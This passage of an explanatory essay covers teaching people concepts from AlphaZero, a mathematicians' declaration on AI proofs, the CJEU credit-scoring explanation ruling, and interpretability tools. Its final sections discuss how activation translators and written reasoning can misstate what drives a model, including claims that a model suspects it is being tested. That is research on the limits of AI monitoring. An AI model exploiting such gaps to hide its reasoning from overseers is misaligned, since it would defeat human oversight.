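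According to the study's subtitle, explanations generated by language models "do not yet suffice" for teaching the strategy. Across all participants, the experts' explanations did not suffice either, so the models may not have been the main problem. The models also dated from early 2025, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones might write better lessons. The finding about the graders is a more general warning that neither a model's judgement of how educational a text is nor a reader's rating of how clear it is replaces a test of what people learned.

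### Looking for a concept in AlphaZero

In all these studies, the program learned rules that experts already knew, and the pupils were novices. Teaching the best players in the world is harder, because the teacher must first find something they don't know. Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that learned only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and proposes moves, with a search through possible continuations.

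Some of what AlphaZero learned is familiar to human chess players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from the network's internal activations. Networks may also learn things that people have no name for. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) examines a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones. This suggests that the network's final decisions depend on something other than the usual human concepts, but it does not show that people could learn it.

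*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) treats a concept as a direction in the network. When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, z. A concept is a list of weights of the same length, v, and the sum of the products, v·z, measures how strongly the concept is present.

To find v, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one that it had considered and rejected. They looked for the v with the smallest total of absolute weights, |v₁| + |v₂| + …, such that

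v·z(preferred) ≥ v·z(rejected)

at every step of the two lines. (Taken literally, a list of zeros would satisfy this, so the difference has to exceed some positive margin.) Keeping the total small makes most of the weights zero, which is what makes the direction sparse. If a layer had only three numbers, and these were 2, 5 and 1 for the preferred line and 2, 1 and 4 for the rejected one, the weights 0, 1 and 0 would do. Each real concept had to satisfy many such conditions at once, since the researchers compared the preferred line with several rejected ones. They also reversed the inequality to find plans that work by avoiding something.

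They searched for new concepts where these seemed likely, using positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, which means it would score about 61% against the other. They also chose two layers of the network in which the representations of AlphaZero's games were more varied than those of human grandmasters' games. In one of these layers, a sample of AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games, even though the positions themselves were no more varied.

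### Filtering for what can be taught and what is new

To find which directions were useful for teaching, Schut and colleagues first tried to teach each concept to a program. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. For the concepts illustrated in the paper, the weaker version improved much more when trained on the concept's positions than on random ones. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

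The researchers then filtered for novelty by trying to rebuild each concept's vector v from the main directions in human games and again from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

A concept that passes the second filter is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Grandmasters may still know the concept but rarely play it, for example because it is too risky against a human opponent. Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty is partly subjective, since a new concept may combine known ideas in an unfamiliar way.

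One of their examples shows such a combination. In an early position, a grandmaster proposed a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of the opponent's king, then withdrew the bishop to the square the grandmaster had suggested. The pawn move weakened the king enough to let White give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for pieces worth six. Without it, the same sacrifice would lose. Provoking a weakness is a standard idea in chess, but giving up a queen for a long-term advantage is rare.

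### Four grandmasters

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first tried to solve the puzzles on their own, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried to solve new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

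| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives the last result as 44%, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal version lists 15 puzzles but still reports a gain of 6 points, which fits 16.

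All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. But the numbers for each person are small, and the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before. Even for the first, who gained the most, luck can't be ruled out entirely. If the five puzzles this grandmaster solved had been scattered at random among the 24 in the two tests, all five would have fallen in the second test about 2% of the time. A gain this large is also more likely to appear by chance among four people than in one.

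The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for whole-number changes with this pattern and average. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, which is still evidence of an improvement, but weaker evidence than the reported standard error implies.

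A greater weakness is that the study had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned the specific concepts, or they may only have noticed in the second phase that these puzzles called for strange moves and started to look for them. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and reply that players at this level look for surprising ideas anyway. They could have checked by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's continuations for random positions, as they had done with the student program. Without such a comparison, the experiment does not meet Michie's standard for ultra-strong learning, which requires people to do better than they would have done by studying alone. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and say that a larger study is needed.

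Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero also blurs the difference between a transfer test and a simulation test. The grandmasters worked on new positions without the machine, as a transfer test requires, but they got credit for predicting its move. In chess, the two tests largely coincide because AlphaZero plays better than any human. Even so, a grandmaster who found a different but equally good move would have been marked wrong, and the study did not measure whether anyone won more games afterwards. The difference matters for weaker models because people can learn to predict a model's mistakes without recognizing them as mistakes. Among the people who priced apartments, those who predicted the model best were also the most misled by one of its mistakes.

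It is also unclear what the grandmasters were supposed to understand. They called the ideas "clever" and "not natural", and one of them could explain in detail why a particular queen move was useful. But the researchers admit that the common element in two puzzles for the same concept is not immediately obvious. The researchers tried to relate that concept to named ones, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. Because they did not state the intended meaning, we can compare it with what the grandmasters took from the puzzles only by looking at the grandmasters' moves. The example positions avoided the need for a new word, but left open whether they shared a single idea.

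### Solving and understanding in mathematics

A chess player can benefit from a good move without being able to explain it, but many mathematicians consider explanation the point of their work. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce "is human understanding".

AI has made the distinction urgent because it can now solve major open problems. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September 2026, presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. It came a week after AI settled one of the field's biggest open problems, according to Scientific American's report, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026). The signatories accept that AI can solve such problems, but they object to companies using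 famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

The signatories argue that, in the past, whoever solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn it from a textbook. If AI companies announce solutions in quick succession, without isolating the new methods or citing the work they build on, mathematicians may get the answers without this process. The signatories also fear for the training of students, who often work on a problem mainly to develop their skills. They do think AI could deepen understanding, depending on how the people who control it use it.

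In the terms of the chess study, the declaration is a request for the concept as well as the move. But a good move applies to one position, whereas mathematicians can use a proved theorem in their own work without the model and without having followed the proof. This difference favours the other side, because some knowledge has been extracted even if nobody understands why the theorem is true.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a similar point in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which took decades and fills thousands of pages, is more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that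 what counts as understanding changes over time, and that a community can work to interpret a machine's proof as it does a human one. He also considers it a discovery when a celebrated problem turns out to be easy for a machine.

In the other response in Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results but thinks the declaration's criticism is misdirected. Universities have long judged mathematicians by the number of papers they publish, and Doğan finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Doğan thinks the signatories missed a chance to call for changing those rewards.

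Nguyen's examples show that mathematics can advance using results that few people understand, but they do not address the worry about pace. Mathematicians had decades to absorb the classification of finite simple groups as it grew. The declaration gives no evidence that faster solutions have already reduced understanding. Researchers could look for such evidence by having some mathematicians study a machine's proof and others a human proof of the same theorem, then giving both groups a related problem to solve without AI.

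## What a customer must be told about an automated credit score

People who apply for a loan or a phone contract usually have no say in which model scores them and no training in how it works, unlike the grandmasters, who had agreed to study AlphaZero's moves and already knew chess. Applicants depend for an explanation on a company that may have something to lose by giving one. European law still entitles them to one, and in a dispute over a phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out what the explanation must contain.

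### A contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. According to the judgment, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her.

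CK had received only a score and a statement that the company had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not work out from this how the company had reached the score. The company gave her no more information, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK then took the matter to Vienna's administrative court.

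That court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data about her that the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

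The Vienna court had good reason to want a check. The score that the company disclosed to CK indicated very good credit standing, but the operator had turned her down based on an assessment that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. Even a clear explanation of the disclosed score could not have helped her understand the refusal.

### What makes information meaningful

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. To interpret "meaningful", the Court of Justice of the European Union compared translations. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the German and English words can mean both that information is intelligible and that it has some value. The court treated these meanings as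 complementary, so an explanation would have to be both understandable and useful to the customer.

The CJEU also considered that, under the GDPR, people can contest a fully automated decision and give their own view of it, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons. It concluded that they have a "genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show them which of their data the company used. A company cannot avoid this duty by pointing to the complexity of its model.

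The company cannot just send the formula, because the judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The apartment experiments support this, since lay people who saw eight weights were worse at predicting the model's output than people who saw none. But a customer can give a formula to an expert to check, which a short summary does not allow. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) notes that the judges did not consider it necessary to disclose the algorithm.

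The CJEU suggested instead that, in a case like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result. This was only one possibility, so other explanations may also be sufficient. The CJEU added that if the score the company disclosed really differed from the one behind the refusal, the company had to explain the difference.

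Trade secrets can limit an explanation but cannot justify withholding it entirely. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where this would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a member state may not decide the matter in advance. A company that invokes a trade secret, or the privacy of other people in its data, must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. An official or a judge may therefore see the formula even if CK never does. Their task under the judgment is to decide what to disclose, and the CJEU did not expressly require them to test whether the company's explanation is true.

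An earlier judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA helps to explain why a scoring company must explain a refusal made by someone else. According to CDBF, a site on banking and financial law, the judges treated the credit check itself as an automated decision. The Vienna court still had to decide the dispute between CK and the scoring company, because the CJEU only interprets EU law in such cases. In March 2025 the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to make its members aware of the judgment.

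### Several true explanations of one refusal

The judges' suggested message closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, which *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) had proposed years earlier. Such an explanation describes how some inputs would have had to differ, with the others unchanged, for the model to return another result. In the paper's example, a person with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The attribution scores in a SHAP chart don't show what change would have reversed the decision.

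An invented credit model shows how much choice this leaves. Suppose a phone company calculates

score = I + 2.5·A − 10·L,

where I is the customer's income in thousands of euros, A the number of years at the current address and L the number of late payments on record. It accepts anyone who scores at least 33. A customer with an income of €28,000, two years at the same address and one late payment gets 28 + 5 − 10 = 23 points and is ten points short. Each of the following changes would have brought the score to exactly 33:

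| What would have been different | Size of change, unscaled | Size of change, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €38,000 instead of €28,000 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Six years at the address instead of two | 4 | 0.8 |
| No late payment instead of one | 1 | 1.0 |
| Income of €33,000 and four years at the address | 7 | 1.4 |

All four explanations are faithful to the model, so someone has to choose which to send. Wachter and colleagues let software look for the smallest change. If x is the customer's data, x′ the altered data, f the model and y′ the score to reach, the software looks for the x′ that minimises

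λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises altered data whose score misses the target, and the software increases λ until the score is close enough. The second term, d, measures how far the altered data are from the real data. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person's value lies from the median, and then adding up the results. A change of a given size therefore counts for less in a feature where people differ a lot.

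The last column of the table scales the differences using invented deviations of €5,000, five years and one late payment. The smallest change in that column is four more years at the same address. The unscaled column adds up the raw differences, and its smallest change is removing the late payment. The explanation a customer receives therefore depends on the choice of scaling, a technical setting the customer never sees.

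Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For one student with an above-average prediction, they looked for the smallest change to these inputs that would make the prediction average. The result again depended on whether they scaled the distances. With unscaled distances, the grade average fell from 3.7 to an impossible −1.6 and the exam score hardly changed. With scaled distances, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score dropped from 48 to 32.4.

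For the two Black students among the five examples, the scaled method changed their exam scores and changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But an explanation that leaves race unchanged does not rule out an effect of race, because it describes only some of the factors behind the result. A company could therefore send a rejected customer a true explanation that mentions only income, even if the customer's ethnic group also lowered the score.

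### What a customer may wrongly conclude

Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The four messages in the table differ greatly in how well they serve these aims. The customer can't undo a late payment but can contest the record if it is wrong. The message about income may help someone who expects a pay rise, while the one about the address helps only someone who is willing to wait four years. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several explanations where one is not enough, and considering what the person can change.

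A helpful message can still mislead the customer, because it is true only if everything else stays the same. Suppose the customer reads that an income of €38,000 would have been enough, and takes a job at that salary in another city. The time at the current address falls to zero and the new score is 38 + 0 − 10 = 28, so the company refuses again. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as independent. They argue that a model of how features affect one another would be extremely hard to build and to explain to lay people, and that customers can use simple counterfactuals to check their data for errors.

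A customer may also mistake the change mentioned in the message for the whole reason. Someone who reads only about the address could easily conclude that the late payment did not matter, although it lowered the score by ten points.

Wachter and colleagues describe counterfactuals as easy to digest, but in Xuan and colleagues' interviews, charts showing what would happen if a feature changed often failed to correct lay people's mistakes. That result may not apply to one-sentence counterfactuals. A simulation test could settle this by having customers read a counterfactual and then predict the model's decision on other applicants, including one who had changed jobs and moved. The test should also let customers answer that they cannot tell.

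### What a lender may prefer to send

A company might well prefer the message about the address to the other three, because it is true, reveals little about the model, and gives the customer nothing to dispute. A customer told about the late payment might check the record and complain. A true but unhelpful message costs the company no more than a helpful one, so it is not a costly signal in the economists' sense, and the customer cannot infer that the company is being open.

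Companies have some legitimate reasons for saying little. Wachter and colleagues mention trade secrets, the privacy of others and the risk that people will manipulate the system. For example, a customer who knew that their address affected the score might keep an old one on file. Wachter and colleagues see an advantage in counterfactuals because they explain a decision without disclosing the model's workings. But as Bordt and colleagues warned, the customer then has little chance of noticing what a company has left out.

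After the judgment, the law firm Arthur Cox gave advice that reflects the same interest. Its *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* suggests that companies prepare a simple explanation of the process and the data involved, so that they might not have to disclose technical information such as algorithms. This shows that a company can have a reason to explain a decision besides informing the customer. The advice is about protecting secrets, not misleading customers, and it is not evidence that lenders choose unhelpful explanations.

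The judgment somewhat limits the company's choice. Customers must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the GDPR separately entitles them to a copy of those data. In the invented case, the customer would learn that late payments count and could see that the record contains one. A company that sent only the sentence about the address would arguably break the first rule, although it could cite the judges' remark that such a sentence might be enough.

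### The AI Act and American law

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR did not create a legally binding right to an explanation. The CJEU has since held that it does, but only for decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that these include systems that assess creditworthiness.

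Article 13 of the Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need only be based on the system's output, so the right applies even if an employee made the final decision.

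The two duties are linked, because a deployer that doesn't understand a score can hardly explain it to a customer, but they start on different dates. Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

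It is less clear whether a customer refused credit today can rely on Article 86. The amended list of dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* makes no exception for it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Until this is settled, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

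Opinions differ on how much Article 86 will add. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An academic opinion piece from AlgoSoc predicts that the article will have limited practical effect, because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The new right would matter most where an employee takes part in the decision, because the GDPR right may not apply there.

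In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. For the invented customer, these might be "late payment on record" and "short time at current address". These reasons identify what counted against the customer but not how much would have had to change. A counterfactual gives that amount but may omit one of the reasons. A customer who received both could learn that the late payment counted and that the company would have accepted the application without it, and would then have good reason to check whether the payment was really late.

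## Showing people the inside of a language model

A customer whose application is rejected depends on the company for an explanation, whereas users of a language model can ask it directly for its reasons and get a fluent reply. The model generates that reply like any other text, by predicting one word or part of a word after another, so the stated reasons may differ from what produced the earlier answer.

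In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) set up a case in which the cause of a model's mistake is known. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right option in the first 30 questions and a wrong option in the last. Sometimes the model chose the marked option on the last question but answered correctly without the square, so the square had caused the mistake. They cite earlier studies showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal such causes.

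Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Researchers therefore want to look at the model's internal activity as well as its text.

### The logit lens

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, then revises the list in one layer after another. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation h by a table of weights W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores s into probabilities for the next token:

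s = W·h, and pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The logit lens takes the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, and applies it to activations from the middle layers. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, 2 and 1, and the vocabulary has three words. If the weights are (2, 0) for "France", (1, 1) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Rome", the scores are 4, 3 and 1, and the probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 4%. The lens would display "France" for this activation, with "Paris" second.

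*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets people without training in machine learning look inside large open models. In one example, a Llama model with 70 billion weights is given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". At layer 20, the closest word to the activation for "Tower" is "France", and the third closest is "Paris". An activation can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, so the words "is in the city of" did not contribute to this ranking.

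Even if "Paris" ranks first in the middle layers, the model may not use it to complete the sentence, because later layers may overwrite it. The model may also rely on information that never appears among the top-ranked words.

### Activation patching

To find out whether an activation matters, researchers can copy it into another run. The experiment takes three runs:

1. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations.
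2. The model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome".
3. The model runs the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with the saved one from the same layer of the Eiffel Tower run.

The Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, the last of which is "um". Lincroft and colleagues found that replacing the layer-20 activation for "um" with the one for "Tower" was enough to change the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The result doesn't prove that the model stores the location nowhere else, or that layer 20 matters for other landmarks. Researchers test both claims by repeating the experiment across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. A beginner who tries a single pair and sees no change can't tell whether the information was elsewhere, the prompts were badly chosen or the tool was broken.

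PatchLens uses the original logit lens because it applies the model's own final step and needs no fitting to each model, although its readings are only approximate. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a more elaborate alternative, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a slight change in each input number would change each output number, and this lens averages such tables over many token positions. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, fits a table to each and largely discards clusters that give poor readings. In what they describe as preliminary tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. But a teacher would have to explain an extra calculation that the model never performs.

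### Philosophers with a grid of words

Before designing the tool, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students who had no background in machine learning research. The students used the logit lens through a programming notebook, which showed the results as a heatmap with layers on one axis and tokens on the other. Ten of the 13 were at most slightly familiar with heatmaps, and students had trouble relating the plot to the model.

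Nine of the ten students who completed the exploration found signs of potentially interesting behaviour. One tested for gender stereotypes by giving the model a list of pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", ending in "pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student did not know how to use this to "draw firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior".

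That caution was justified, since one prompt cannot establish a stereotype. The students could read individual words in the display but did not know how to design a series of experiments around them. Several either said that they trusted the logit lens because of conversations with the workshop's facilitators or declined to give an opinion of such techniques. Some became less confident that they could explain how language models work, especially those who had been most confident before. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a more realistic view of the students' own knowledge rather than a loss of understanding.

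### Sixty-one beginners

PatchLens replaced the notebook with a grid of words and guided exercises, and let users patch by dragging one cell onto another. Lincroft and colleagues compared it with Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive tool that teaches the parts of a language model. They recruited people online with no formal background in AI and randomly assigned them to a tool. After using the tool, each person answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

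| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated ability to explain the material, of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

The difference in knowledge is inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. Transformer Explainer could therefore have a sizeable advantage, but PatchLens is unlikely to have an advantage of more than about a third of a question.

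Lincroft and colleagues interpret this result as evidence about what such a test measures. In one question, every answer option mentioned the model's "weights", a term that Transformer Explainer uses but the PatchLens exercises do not. PatchLens users could have understood the idea without recognising the word. But that question accounts for only about a quarter of the gap, and PatchLens users were still 0.91 questions behind on the other 12. The test also covered only material that both tools could teach, so it did not measure whether anyone learned what a patching experiment establishes. Nobody took the test before using the tools, so it cannot show how much people learned from either one.

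The difference in prompt writing is much clearer, but it is a difference in behaviour rather than understanding. PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its exercises suggest that users write their own. Transformer Explainer opens with an example already on the screen, and nine of its users never ran a prompt. PatchLens users mostly modelled their questions on the exercises. One exercise contained the prompt "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is", which demonstrates that the model has access only to the text it is given. One person repeated the test with a favourite kind of pet.

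A simulation test would come closer to measuring what PatchLens is meant to teach. People could see two new prompts and the activation to copy, then predict whether the model's answer would change.

### Inventing words for a machine's concepts

The logit lens can display only words that are already in the model's vocabulary, and people understand those words in their own way. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that relying on existing words is too limiting because people and machines conceptualize the world differently. It treats interpretability as a two-way communication problem in which people need to refer to machine concepts and convey their own concepts to machines. It proposes coining new words for both purposes.

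Their example is a unit in a neural network that researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Readers who see this familiar name may assume that the machine's concept is the same as theirs. A new label, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", would remind them to look for differences. This is the opposite of Condry's advice to use familiar forms, but it might be wise, given the biologists whose maps merely confirmed their expectations.

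A useful word must be neither too specific nor too general. Hewitt and colleagues compare a full description of a network's calculations to a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, which people would rarely need. A word like "thing" conveys little because it applies to almost everything.

One objection to coining new words is that people can already describe a new concept in a sentence or a paragraph. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but point out that short words can be combined. The word "house" fits easily into "houseboat" and "courthouse", whereas a paragraph describing a house would be unwieldy in either. Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that systems which outperform people are likely to widen the gap between human and machine concepts. They cite a study of AlphaZero's chess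 concepts as evidence that people can learn unfamiliar ones, though the study had no control group.

Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to a language model by giving the word an embedding, the list of numbers with which a model represents a token. They then adjust only those numbers, using data showing which replies better fit the word's concept. Anyone can then use the word in an ordinary prompt. One new word let them control the length of the model's replies, and another produced more varied replies.

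Both experiments taught the model a human concept and measured success by how the model responded, so they don't test whether a person can learn a concept from a machine. A third word, for the model's own notion of a good reply, is meant to convey a concept from the model to people. People may learn what the model rates highly by reading its replies to prompts that contain this word. They would still have to work out what those replies have in common, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's moves. Hewitt and colleagues distinguish being able to refer to a concept from understanding it.

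An experiment could test people's understanding and whether a new label improves it. People would study replies produced with the new word, then predict which of two new replies the model would rate higher. Half would see the label "good" and half would see an invented word. If Hewitt and colleagues are right about familiar labels, people who see the invented word should be less likely to substitute their own idea of a good reply.

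### Translating activations into English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a different approach, which writes a short description of an activation in whole sentences of ordinary English. It uses two adapted copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h where a word would normally enter and writes the description. The other, the reconstructor, produces an estimate ĥ of the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ.

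This is almost pure signalling, but the receiver during training is another machine, and the two copies could settle on a code that no person can read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that the developers guard against this by first training the copies on summaries of the preceding text. They then penalise the verbaliser for drifting from the style of those summaries.

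The usual measure of success is

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E stands for an average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. If always guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 10, and the descriptions reduce it to 3, the score is 0.7. Translators for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld object that such a score shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description may still be false, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

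### Right conversation, wrong details

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this objection on one of the released translators. The translator's reconstructor served as the reader and compared each description with the real activation. The original description matched better than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It matched better than a copy with one claim made false, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", only 60% of the time. With 35 conversations tested, the 50% expected from guessing is within the margin of error.

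The size of the reconstruction errors helps to explain this. They are angles between the rebuilt activation and the real one:

| Change to the description | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light rewording that keeps every claim true | 1.78° |
| Description of a different conversation | 23.86° |

A true description in slightly different words scored worse in training than a false one in nearly the same words, so training did little to make the verbaliser get individual details right. Denamganaï regards the reconstructor as a generous stand-in for a human reader because it was trained with the verbaliser and has access to the activation. But a person who had the conversation could easily check whether it was about trademarks. The result is more worrying for claims about a model's intentions, which this experiment did not test.

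*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in four released translators. A language model judged whether the source text supported each claim in a description. It also answered questions about the text using only the description, and tried to pick the true continuation from ten candidates.

| Model under study | Questions about the text | True continuation found | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
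|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

The descriptions were very informative even though most of their claims lacked support. In one case, the source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was about somebody's real name, but gave three invented names, including "Kristopher Ellis". When Lek and colleagues trained their own translators, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction quality improved.

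These percentages do not measure how often the descriptions were wrong about the model. A claim that the model suspects it is being tested could be correct even if the source text never mentions a test. Such claims are the main reason to have a translator, and also the hardest to verify.

### What the translations are good for

Researchers can use a translation as a lead and check it by other means. In a case Šekrst and Geld recount, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English speakers in another language. The translations suggested that the model was treating the user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts but not the replies.

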